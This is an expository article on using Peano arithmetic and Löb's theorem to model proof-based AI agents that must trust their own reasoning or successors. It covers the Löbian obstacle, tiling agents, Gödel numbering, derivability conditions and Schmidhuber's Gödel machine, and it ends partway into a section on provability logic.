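# Peano arithmetic as a toy model of agents that reason about themselves

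## Agents that act only on what they can prove

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It consists of axioms for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and induction, and everything that follows from them. Logicians have long used it to study what mathematics can prove about itself. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment that studies idealised reasoners mathematically, use it to model an agent that trusts only proofs from the axioms of PA or a similar theory. They ask whether that agent could examine and approve of its own way of reasoning, or that of a successor built to the same design.

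Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem in a 2011 talk. He and Marcello Herreshoff then worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, and in 2013 released a draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty about self-trust, named after the logician Martin Löb. Yudkowsky announced the draft in a post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which credits two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013, with refining the work. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped at the first, according to the post.

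### The two registers

Suppose a machine has two registers, and an agent may write a number into each. If the numbers have sum 8 and product 12, the agent earns $20. If it leaves the registers alone, it earns nothing. Any other outcome costs it $1000.

The answer is 2 and 6, in either order, since these are the roots of t² − 8t + 12 = 0. An agent that guesses a pair it thinks is correct with probability p can expect 20p − 1000(1 − p) dollars, so it expects to make money only when p is above 1000/1020, or a little over 98 per cent.

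A proof-based agent does not guess at all. It takes an action only when its theory proves that the action achieves its goal. Call the theory T. The agent runs through candidate pairs, searches for a proof in T that writing a given pair would make the sum 8 and the product 12, and writes the pair once it has the proof. If the search turns up nothing within the time allowed, the agent leaves the registers alone and loses nothing. (PA is about numbers and has no vocabulary for registers, so T also needs a few axioms that connect the act of writing with what the registers then hold. For a machine this simple they are easy to supply.)

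Suppose the agent can also build a second agent, perhaps one that searches faster, and hand the registers over to it. The same rule applies to building as to any other action, except that it must allow for the second agent finding no proof and doing nothing. The first agent therefore looks for a proof that, if it builds the second, the registers will end up either correct or untouched.

If the first agent got that proof by working out exactly what the second agent will write, it would already have found 6 and 2 and would have no use for a helper. So it needs an argument from the second agent's design that holds whatever numbers the second agent picks. The argument is roughly that the second agent writes a pair only after it finds a proof that the pair is correct. So if it writes a pair, a proof exists that the pair is correct, and therefore the pair is correct.

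The plan to delegate depends on its last step, which goes from "there is a proof" to "it is true". Most people would take this step without noticing, but a proof-based agent has to derive it from its axioms. Whether it can depends on exactly what "proof" and "true" mean here.

### Proofs in Peano arithmetic

PA is written in first-order logic, a formal language with variables, an equals sign, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" (written →), and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). "First-order" means that the quantifiers range over individual objects, in this case numbers, and never over sets or properties of those objects. To this PA adds the symbol 0, a symbol S for "the successor of", and symbols for addition and multiplication. The number 2 is then SS0, and 6 is SSSSSS0. There are six single axioms:

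1. ∀x: Sx ≠ 0
2. ∀x ∀y: if Sx = Sy, then x = y
3. ∀x: x + 0 = x
4. ∀x ∀y: x + Sy = S(x + y)
5. ∀x: x · 0 = 0
6. ∀x ∀y: x · Sy = (x · y) + x

The remaining axiom is induction, and here the first-order setting makes a difference. Cockburn (2013), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, gives Peano's axioms in words, with induction as a claim about sets: if a set of natural numbers contains zero, and contains the successor of each of its members, then it contains every natural number. A first-order theory of numbers cannot quantify over sets. PA therefore replaces the single claim with a template, which logicians call an axiom schema. For every formula φ(x) of the language there is one axiom:

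if φ(0), and ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx)), then ∀x φ(x).

Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, but a short program can list them all and check whether a given sentence is one of them.

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of them either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule of inference to earlier lines. Here is a proof, slightly abbreviated, that 6 + 2 = 8, which is half of what the agent must show before it writes 6 and 2:

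1. 6 + 0 = 6 (axiom 3)
2. 6 + S0 = S(6 + 0) (axiom 4)
3. 6 + S0 = S6 (put line 1 into line 2)
4. 6 + SS0 = S(6 + S0) (axiom 4)
5. 6 + SS0 = SS6 (put line 3 into line 4)

SS6 is eight S's followed by 0, so line 5 gives the sum the agent wanted. The proof that 6 · 2 = 12 is longer but not conceptually harder.

Neither proof needs induction, but proofs of general claims usually do. For example, the statement that 0 + x = x for every x looks like axiom 3 with the terms swapped, but proving it takes induction. Axiom 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + x = x, then axiom 4 gives 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx. The general statement then follows by the induction axiom for the formula "0 + x = x". Without induction, the other axioms prove the equation for each particular number, such as 0 + 6 = 6, but not for all numbers at once. The agent that wants to delegate is trying to prove a general claim of this sort, about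 whatever pair the helper may write.

A program can check a proof mechanically by confirming each line. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing a test for being a proof with a test for being a theorem, since systems as strong as PA usually lack the second. A designer can therefore connect a proof checker to the agent's output so that the registers change only when the checker receives a valid proof, but can't guarantee that a search for a proof will end. This is why the agent has a time limit, and why it helps to have a harmless option available if the agent finds no proof in time.

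### Consistency, soundness and nonstandard numbers

From here on, a theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. A proof-based agent needs a consistent theory, because in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. An agent with an inconsistent theory could find a proof that writing 1 and 1 achieves the goal, and it would then write them and lose $1000.

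A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every sound theory is consistent, since no contradiction is true, but some consistent theories are unsound. The usual example relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Gödel coded proofs as numbers, so "PA proves a contradiction" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. The example adds this sentence to PA as a new axiom. If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA alone would refute the new axiom and thereby prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, but it is unsound because its new axiom is false.

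Suppose the machine also has a switch that pays $20 if PA proves a contradiction and costs $1000 if it does not. An agent that uses the enlarged theory proves in one line that the switch pays $20, so it flips the switch and loses $1000, even though it never contradicts itself.

A false sentence can be consistent with all the axioms of PA because those axioms also hold in structures other than the ordinary numbers. A structure in which a theory's axioms hold is called a model of the theory, and the ordinary numbers are the standard model of PA. Thoralf Skolem showed in the 1930s that there are others. We can prove this by adding to PA a new constant c and the infinitely many axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ S0, c ≠ SS0 and so on. A proof is finite, so any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and the ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set of them if c stands for a large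 enough number. The new theory is therefore consistent. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model, and in a model of this one c is larger than every ordinary number. Such a model is called nonstandard. It begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and then contains further elements that can't be reached by counting from zero.

The set version of induction would exclude these extra elements. The ordinary numbers form a set that contains zero and the successor of each of its members, so by that axiom nothing lies outside the set. First-order induction covers only sets that some formula of the language describes, and no formula describes exactly the ordinary numbers inside a nonstandard model. Where "PA proves a contradiction" holds in such a model, the "number" that codes the supposed proof is one of the extra elements, so nobody could decode it into a finite list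 of lines.

A first-order theory proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models, so an agent that reasons in PA can prove a claim about the ordinary numbers only if the claim also holds in the nonstandard models. Any proofs the helper finds will be ordinary finite proofs, but the first agent has to reason about them with axioms that do not rule out nonstandard proofs, which are coded by nonstandard numbers.

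### Approving one's own way of deciding

An agent is reflectively consistent if, when it examines how it makes decisions, its own standards give it no reason to change. Yudkowsky introduced the notion in decision theory, with Newcomb's problem as his main case. A Predictor that is almost never wrong has put a million dollars in a closed box B if it foresaw that the agent would take only B, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take box A, which holds $1000. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best causal effects, so it takes both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. But suppose the same agent can rewrite itself before the Predictor makes its prediction. Adopting the rule "take only B when facing this problem" would then cause the million to be in B, so the agent would choose to replace causal decision theory with the new rule in this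 case. It is therefore reflectively inconsistent.

Some writers use the term more loosely and require only that a decision system be able to approve building systems like itself. An agent that accepts any plan whose expected value clears some threshold meets this requirement, because it will accept another agent with the same threshold. It may also accept an agent that maximises expected value, so it need not keep its current design. The register example requires only the looser sense, since the first agent must be able to approve its own design but need not prefer it to all others.

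Reflective consistency is a property of an agent with a rule for acting, whereas logical consistency is a property of a theory, regardless of how anyone uses it. The causal agent in Newcomb's problem can do all its calculations in PA without reaching a contradiction and still want to rewrite itself.

A more closely related idea is dynamic consistency, which means keeping to one's plans as time passes. People often violate it in a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a certain $2400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2500, yet prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2400. Suppose a game has a 34 per cent chance of going ahead, and a switch, initially set to the certain $2400, decides which of the first two prizes it offers. Before the draw, such a person pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game goes ahead, the same person pays another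 penny to set it back. They have spent two cents to return the switch to its original setting, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that a dynamically inconsistent AI system has a motive to rewrite itself. Such an agent is therefore also reflectively inconsistent. The converse does not hold. Suppose a Predictor fills a box with a million dollars only for agents that choose between boxes by alphabetical order. An agent that maximises expected value never changes its mind about which outcome it prefers, but it would still rewrite itself to choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky does not count this against maximising, because the prize depends on how the agent reaches its choice and not on what it chooses.

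Reflective consistency doesn't guarantee soundness either. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence of arithmetic, one agent can use PA plus the sentence and another can use PA plus its negation. Each has grounds to think the other will make mistakes, and neither has a reason to trade its extra axiom for the other's, but at most one of the two theories is sound. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for any feature that can vary between agents in this way, with each agent preferring to keep its own version. An agent can also approve of itself for trivial reasons. One that always picks the alphabetically first option will pick "alphabetical" when asked to choose among decision theories.

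Even so, an agent that cannot approve its own design has trouble as soon as it has to build something. The 2013 draft calls a design "tiling" if agents with that design approve successors of the same design, which approve further successors, and so on without end. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* treats tiling agents and reflective consistency as the same problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the study of tiling began with logical agents, which must prove that their actions meet some criterion.

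The agent at the registers acts only on what it can prove. Suppose it uses a sound theory T that contains PA, and the second agent uses the same theory, proof checker and rule about when to write. Can the first agent prove in T that whatever the second agent does will leave the registers either correct or untouched?

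## Why first-order logic and Peano arithmetic were chosen

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explain in a footnote to the 2013 draft that they chose this setting because reflection in first-order logic, the study of what a theory can prove about itself, has "a great deal of standard machinery". Logicians had worked on it since the 1930s, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could use existing definitions and theorems. In the same footnote, they say that they do not predict that the difficulty they describe will block AI and are not offering the formalism as a design for an AI.

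Having good tools doesn't show that the setting captures anything about real agents. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made a stronger case in a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). An agent can't predict exactly what a smarter successor will do, so it has to reason abstractly, like the first agent at the registers. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but they considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

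They argue that the usual model of a rational agent, the expected utility maximiser, does not reflect this limit. A textbook maximiser already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Faced with the two registers, it would know at once that 2 and 6 are correct, and a faster helper would have nothing left to work out. A proof-based agent knows only what it has proved so far, so it can have a use for a helper. (Demski and colleagues have since gone back to expected utility, and sketch tiling results for agents that maximise it.)

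### What formal proof gives an agent

A simple proof checker controls the agent's output, so a reader can see from the code under what condition the agent acts, however complicated the search for proofs is. But the checker cannot test whether the axioms are true. Suppose an axiom states that a register always holds the last number written to it, but one register has a faulty bit. The agent can then write 2 and 6 because it found a valid proof, and still lose $1000.

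First-order logic also makes clear what it means for a proof not to exist. By the completeness theorem, any sentence that T does not prove is false in at least one model of T. A researcher can therefore describe a model in which a claim is false, and so show that the agent will never find a proof of it. New rules of inference cannot help the agent unless they have the same effect as new axioms, because the standard rules already prove everything that holds in all models of T. The drawback is that a sentence must also hold in the nonstandard models to be provable.

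PA's language refers only to numbers, but Gödel's coding assigns numbers to sentences and proofs, and a program can decide whether one number codes a proof of the sentence that another number codes. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, explains that even quite weak theories of arithmetic can represent any relation that a program can decide. PA can therefore describe proofs, and the agent can reason about sums, programs and other agents' proofs in a single language. No formula of that language expresses "is true", so the agent can state that a proof exists but cannot state in one sentence that everything with a proof is true.

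Deduction is also monotonic, which means that new facts never cancel a proof. If someone adds further axioms to a theory, every old proof is still a proof. So if the first agent proves that its helper is safe, nothing the helper learns later can undo the proof. (Probabilities lack this property, since new evidence can lower them.)

Monotonicity becomes a problem when an axiom is wrong. Suppose the agent writes 6 into the faulty register, reads back 7, and adds the reading to its theory. The old axiom remains and contradicts the reading, so the agent can now prove that any action achieves its goal. A person would conclude that the register was broken and drop the axiom, but deduction can't remove axioms. The setting therefore suits a world that the designer can describe correctly and completely in advance.

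### Proofs about a real processor

Digital circuits come close to being such a world, because a circuit's logical description fully determines its next state from its present state and inputs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal et al., 2009) describes how Intel verified the execution cluster of its Core i7 processor, the component that carries out the data computations for all of the processor's more than 2700 microinstructions.

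Engineers normally test such a design by simulating it on many inputs, but a single instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations. Simulation was also slow, running the whole chip at two or three cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. For the execution cluster, Intel kept some early simulation but made formal verification its main method. Most of the work used symbolic simulation, in which a program runs the circuit on variables instead of particular bits, so that one run can cover every case.

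This method works less well where parts of the circuit depend heavily on one another. For those parts, the engineers wrote inductive invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and that each step preserves. The reasoning is the same as in PA's induction axiom, with clock cycles in place of numbers.

The project took about twenty person-years. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the lowest number for any cluster of the design. One got through because the specification of a floating-point operation was incomplete, and another because the team had not yet verified the relevant logic when the design went to the factory. In the third, the cluster correctly followed its protocol for working with the memory cluster, but the protocol gave the wrong result. Kaivola and colleagues warn that a physical circuit may also diverge from its logical description. At least with a good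 specification, proof can thus cover the inside of a chip thoroughly, but most of what an agent acts on lies outside the chip, where no one has a complete list of axioms.

### Weaker and stronger theories

These reasons also apply to other theories that can describe proofs. The table compares PA with four alternatives. Robinson arithmetic (Q) keeps the six single axioms of PA but replaces induction with the axiom that every number except 0 is a successor. "Weak induction" here means IΣ₁, which allows induction only for formulas of the form "there is a number such that …", where a finite calculation can check the rest. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is the theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their work.

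| Theory | What it can express | Can it verify facts about its own proofs? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson arithmetic (Q) | The same sentences as PA | Particular proofs, but few general facts | Most general claims, even that 0 + x = x for every x |
| Weak induction (IΣ₁) | The same sentences as PA | Yes, including the general facts behind Löb's theorem | Some proofs available in PA, for example that certain very slow programs always halt |
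| Peano arithmetic (PA) | Claims about numbers and, through coding, about programs and proofs | Yes | A description that fits only the ordinary numbers |
| Second-order logic | Claims about all sets of numbers as well; its axioms for arithmetic fit only the ordinary numbers | Yes, once someone fixes a checkable list of rules | Completeness, since no such list yields everything that follows |
| Set theory (ZFC) | Almost all of mathematics | Yes | Economy, since the agent must rely on far stronger axioms |

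The second-order axioms of arithmetic exclude nonstandard numbers, but no program can list everything that follows from them. Because they describe only the ordinary numbers, either each sentence of arithmetic or its negation follows from them, and a program that listed all the consequences would eventually print whichever is true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out, because no consistent theory with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove or disprove every sentence. A second-order agent that needs checkable proofs must therefore use an incomplete list of rules, and those rules also hold in structures with nonstandard numbers.

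The 2013 draft's main negative result would still hold under most of these changes. It rests on Martin Löb's 1955 theorem that if a theory containing PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. The agent can therefore prove the step from "there is a proof" to "it is true" only for claims that its theory already proves. The theorem also holds for some theories weaker than PA. The proof in *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses a checkable list of axioms, enough arithmetic to construct sentences that refer to themselves, and three derivability conditions, which concern what the theory can prove about provability.

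PA and ZFC both meet these requirements. An agent that moves from PA to ZFC can prove that PA is consistent, which gives it some grounds for trusting a helper that uses PA, but it still faces the original problem with a helper that uses ZFC. Moving down to Q doesn't help either. Q cannot prove a key step in the standard proof of Gödel's second theorem, but logicians have shown in another way that Q cannot prove its own consistency. Q also cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x, so an agent that uses it is unlikely to prove anything general about its helper. PA is a convenient middle choice because it has a short list of axioms and enough induction to reason about programs, and most textbooks on the subject use it.

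### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A decade before the draft, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Its initial software consists of a problem solver, which interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the initial software itself. This self-description is not circular, because a program can print its own code.

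The axioms also define a utility function u. Typically this is the expected sum of rewards from the present moment until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ].

The searcher runs many small programs that build proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher initial probability. These programs can alter a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, none of which can add an incorrect line. One instruction turns the present contents of part of the memory into a theorem, so the machine can use what it observes. Another stores a candidate piece of code, the "switchprog", that would carry out a rewrite. The machine runs this code only after it has proved a target theorem of the form

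u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its present software, including the search for other rewrites. If it has the proof before t₁ has passed, it hands control to the switchprog, which may replace almost anything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent at 8 p.m. with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8.30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove quickly that setting off now is better than carrying on as before.

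Schmidhuber claims that every such rewrite is globally optimal, even though the machine accepts the first improvement it can prove rather than waiting for a better one. He argues that the value of not switching already includes everything the searcher might find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and he concludes that the machine could not prove it as long as its axioms are consistent.

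A "globally optimal" rewrite has to beat only what the present searcher would go on to achieve, so a machine with a poor searcher can make one that is far from the best possible. Schmidhuber says that the optimum is relative to the initial search strategy, and that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also not enough, since consistent axioms can still describe the hardware incorrectly.

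The 2013 draft also objects to the claim of global optimality. To evaluate the option of not switching, the machine has to judge rewrites that its searcher has not yet found. All it knows about them in general is that the searcher will have proved each one better than the alternative. To conclude that they really will be better, it has to assume that whatever its own axioms prove is true. It needs the same assumption to evaluate a new program that keeps those axioms and continues searching.

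Schmidhuber considers the worry that later rewrites might be destructive. He replies that the machine makes the first change only if it can prove the change useful with all later changes taken into account. This describes the rule correctly, but it leaves open whether the machine can find such a proof when the later changes matter. He suggests, for instance, that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Unless the machine spends the time it saves on something else, a faster searcher is worth having only if the rewrites it finds are good ones, and that is what the machine has no general way to prove. (The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine drops the demand for proof and tests its rewrites instead.)

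## How arithmetic describes its own proofs, and Löb's theorem

To reason about its helper's proofs, the agent at the registers must be able to express "there is a proof" as a sentence of arithmetic. Gödel's coding assigns a number to each sentence, so that a formula of PA can hold of a number exactly when it is the number of a provable sentence. Löb's theorem follows from three properties of that formula and a method for constructing sentences that refer to their own numbers.

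### Formulas and proofs as numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* first gives each symbol a number. In the notation used here, 0 gets 1, S gets 2, + gets 3, · gets 4 and = gets 5. Brackets and logical symbols get 6 to 10, and the variables x₀, x₁ and so on get 11 upwards.

To code a string of symbols, raise the first prime number to the number of the first symbol, the second prime to the number of the second symbol, and so on, then multiply the results. The symbols of "0 = 0" have the numbers 1, 5 and 1, so the formula's code is

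2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so we can recover the symbols from their code. The number 12 is 2² × 3¹, which gives S followed by 0, or S0. Many numbers don't code anything, but a program can tell which ones do. The codes soon become very large. Written out in full, "6 + 2 = 8" has 21 symbols, and its code has 59 digits.

A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method can code it. If the lines of a proof have codes a, b and c, the proof gets the number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. If the rules for equality allow a proof to start with "0 = 0", that single line is a complete proof with the code 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits. The method only requires that a program could in principle convert a proof into its number and back.

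A program can also check whether a number p codes a proof of a sentence φ. It factors p to get the codes of the lines and factors those to get the formulas. It then checks the proof line by line and confirms that the last line is φ. The check always ends because the proof has finitely many lines. Each step is a calculation with numbers. For example, modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B, becomes an arithmetical relation between the codes of the three formulas.

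Since PA can represent any relation that a program can decide, there is a formula Prf(x, y) such that, for any particular numbers p and n, PA proves Prf(p, n) if p codes a proof of sentence number n, and proves ¬Prf(p, n) if it does not (¬ means "not"). Let ⌜φ⌝ stand for the code of φ. The provability predicate is then

□φ = ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝),

or "some number codes a proof of φ". The sentence □φ is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when PA proves φ. Although no program needs more than a finite calculation to decide Prf(p, n), no program can decide in general whether □φ is true, because nothing limits how large x may be.

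### The three derivability conditions

Löb showed that three properties of □ are enough for his theorem:

- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because any proof of φ has a code n, and PA can prove Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation. PA therefore proves that some number codes a proof of φ.

For D2, a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as a final line by modus ponens. The new proof's code can be calculated from the codes of the two original proofs, and PA can prove that this construction always works.

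D3 is much harder to prove, because PA itself has to carry out the reasoning behind D1. It must prove that whenever a number codes a proof of φ, there is also a proof that it does. PA uses induction to show that every successful calculation that checks such a code, however long, can be turned into a proof. The argument takes about a dozen pages, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

None of the three conditions allows PA to infer φ from □φ. D1 goes in the opposite direction, and applies only when PA has already proved φ. PA does not in general prove φ → □φ either, since that would mean every truth has a proof.

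The conditions simplify a set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used in 1939. Other formulas also satisfy them, so they do not define provability. For example, the formula "x codes a sentence" meets all three, because PA proves it for the code of every sentence.

### Constructing a sentence about its own number

The diagonal lemma states that for any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves

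D ↔ C(⌜D⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if". So whatever property of numbers C expresses, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has that property.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* works by substituting a formula's own code number into it. For example, the symbols in "x₀ = 0" are numbered 11, 5 and 1, so the formula's code is 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,488,320. Replacing x₀ with this number gives the false sentence "2,488,320 = 0". This sentence contains the code of the original formula, but not its own code.

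To get a sentence that mentions its own code, the formula itself has to refer to the act of substitution. Let sub(n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the number n into formula number n. A program can calculate sub(n), so PA can describe it. Now let B(x) be the formula

"no number codes a proof of sentence number sub(x)".

B(x) has some code k. Put k in place of x, and call the resulting sentence G:

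"no number codes a proof of sentence number sub(k)".

By definition, sub(k) is the code of the sentence that results from putting k into formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), and putting k into it gives G. So sub(k) is the code of G. PA can verify this calculation, and it therefore proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

The same construction works for any other C(x) in place of "no number codes a proof of sentence number x".

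People often describe G as a sentence that says "I am not provable". The encyclopedia entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* advises caution about this description, because the lemma guarantees only that G and ¬□G have the same truth value, not the same meaning. The arguments below use only the equivalence.

### Why PA cannot prove its own consistency

Let ⊥ stand for a false sentence that PA refutes, such as 0 = S0. PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses its consistency.

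If PA is consistent, it does not prove G. If it did, it would also prove □G by D1. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so PA would prove ¬□G as well, a contradiction.

This argument shows from outside that if PA is consistent, then G has no proof. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem comes from repeating the argument inside PA. PA proves each of these lines:

1. G → (□G → ⊥) (from G ↔ ¬□G)
2. □(G → (□G → ⊥)) (line 1, by D1)
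3. □G → (□□G → □⊥) (line 2, by D2 twice)
4. □G → □□G (D3)
5. □G → □⊥ (lines 3 and 4)
6. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G (line 5)
7. ¬□⊥ → G (line 6 and G ↔ ¬□G)

If PA also proved ¬□⊥, then by line 7 it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. Gödel announced the result in October 1930, according to *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020), and sketched a proof in his 1931 paper.

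The theorem also means that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove of any sentence that the sentence is unprovable in PA. Everything follows from ⊥, so PA proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ. If PA proved ¬□φ for some φ, it would therefore prove ¬□⊥ too. For example, PA refutes 5 + 2 = 8, but it cannot prove that 5 + 2 = 8 is unprovable in PA.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency. But the lack of such a proof still limits a proof-based agent. The agent can use any theorem as a premise when it reasons about other agents, and by the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory's own consistency is not one of its theorems.

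### The proof of Löb's theorem

The diagonal lemma also gives an opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H such that PA proves H ↔ □H. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves H. The equivalence alone does not seem to settle the question, since H could be true and provable or false and unprovable.

Löb showed that PA proves H. By his theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ for a sentence φ, then it also proves φ. This applies to H because PA proves the equivalence H ↔ □H, which includes □H → H.

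To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is the code of a provable sentence, then φ", gives a sentence L for which PA proves line 1. It then proves all the others:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ) (diagonal lemma)
2. □(L → (□L → φ)) (line 1, by D1)
3. □L → □(□L → φ) (line 2, by D2)
4. □L → (□□L → □φ) (line 3, by D2)
5. □L → □□L (D3)
6. □L → □φ (lines 4 and 5)
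7. □φ → φ (the supposition)
8. □L → φ (lines 6 and 7)
9. L (lines 1 and 8)
10. □L (line 9, by D1)
11. φ (lines 8 and 10)

The proof uses the supposition only at line 7. The first six lines hold for any φ, and they show within PA that if L has a proof, so does φ. Line 7 then lets us infer φ from "φ has a proof". Line 8 is therefore the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so L is a theorem, and φ follows.

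The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because if PA proves φ, it proves ψ → φ for every sentence ψ. So PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. For example, PA proves that if 6 + 2 = 8 has a proof, then 6 + 2 = 8, but only because it proves 6 + 2 = 8. If PA is consistent, it does not prove the corresponding statement for 5 + 2 = 8. The second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥.

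If PA is sound, every sentence of the form □φ → φ is true, and Löb's theorem does not contradict this. Logicians have studied the effects of adding these sentences as new axioms, called reflection principles. The proof of Löb's theorem is the same for any theory T that contains PA, with □ now meaning "T proves".

### Curry's paradox

The trick in this proof closely resembles a paradox that the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates it with a proof that Santa Claus exists. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then if C is true, Santa Claus exists, because that is what C states. Since we supposed that C is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is C itself, so C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

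Curry's argument works for any conclusion in place of Santa Claus. It relies on being able to infer, for any sentence, that the sentence is true, and to infer the sentence from the claim that it is true. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", and PA restricts both inferences. D1 gives □φ from φ only when φ is a theorem, and the inference from □φ to φ is available only because Löb's theorem assumes that PA proves □φ → φ. If PA proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every φ, just as Curry's argument does.

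In Inference (2021), the philosopher Graham Priest compares Löb's proof with Curry's argument. Both use self-reference and a rule called contraction, which goes from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". The usual response is to accept Löb's proof and reject the free use of "true" in Curry's. Priest finds this unsatisfactory because, on the usual view, some instances of the principle about truth are false, whereas every instance of □φ → φ is true, even when it has no proof. He thinks an adequate theory of arithmetic ought to prove every instance of □φ → φ.

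Priest describes arithmetics that prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □φ → φ. They use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other sentence, and they prove both G and its negation. Modus ponens fails in them, which blocks Löb's argument. They would be little use to the agent at the registers, because it needs modus ponens to get from "the helper has a proof of φ" to φ using □φ → φ.

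### Proofs with nonstandard numbers

Nonstandard models give another explanation and proof of Löb's theorem. If PA does not prove a sentence φ, then PA plus ¬φ is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, this enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it has a model in which "PA plus ¬φ proves a contradiction" holds.

PA proves that any proof of a contradiction from ¬φ can be turned into a proof of φ, so □φ also holds in the model. But ¬φ holds there too, because it is one of the theory's axioms. So □φ → φ is false in a model of PA, and PA does not prove it.

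Suppose φ is 5 + 2 = 8. The model contains an element p that satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of 5 + 2 = 8". For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code such a proof, so p must be nonstandard. It codes either a list with more lines than any ordinary number, or a list in which some lines have more symbols than any ordinary number. Yet p satisfies every condition in the formula Prf, and the axioms of PA provide no other criterion for being a proof.

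A person can rule such proofs out by arguing that PA is sound. The axioms of PA are true, and its rules lead from truths only to truths, so by induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof is true. The argument cannot be carried out in PA, because PA's induction axioms apply only to formulas of its language, and no formula of that language expresses "line n is true".

Since PA is sound, it proves □φ only when φ has a proof in PA. Adding the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA gives an unsound theory that lacks this property. This theory proves that every sentence has a proof in PA, and it also proves its own inconsistency.

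### Provability logic

The proofs above used D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma, but not the details of Gödel's coding. They otherwise treated □ as a symbol that attaches to sentences. Provability logic studies this symbol on its own. The standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas are built from ⊥ and letters such as p and q, which stand for arbitrary sentences, using the usual connectives and □, but no quantifiers.

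The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the axioms as all formulas with the form of a tautology (that is, true whatever their letters stand for), and all formulas of these two forms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

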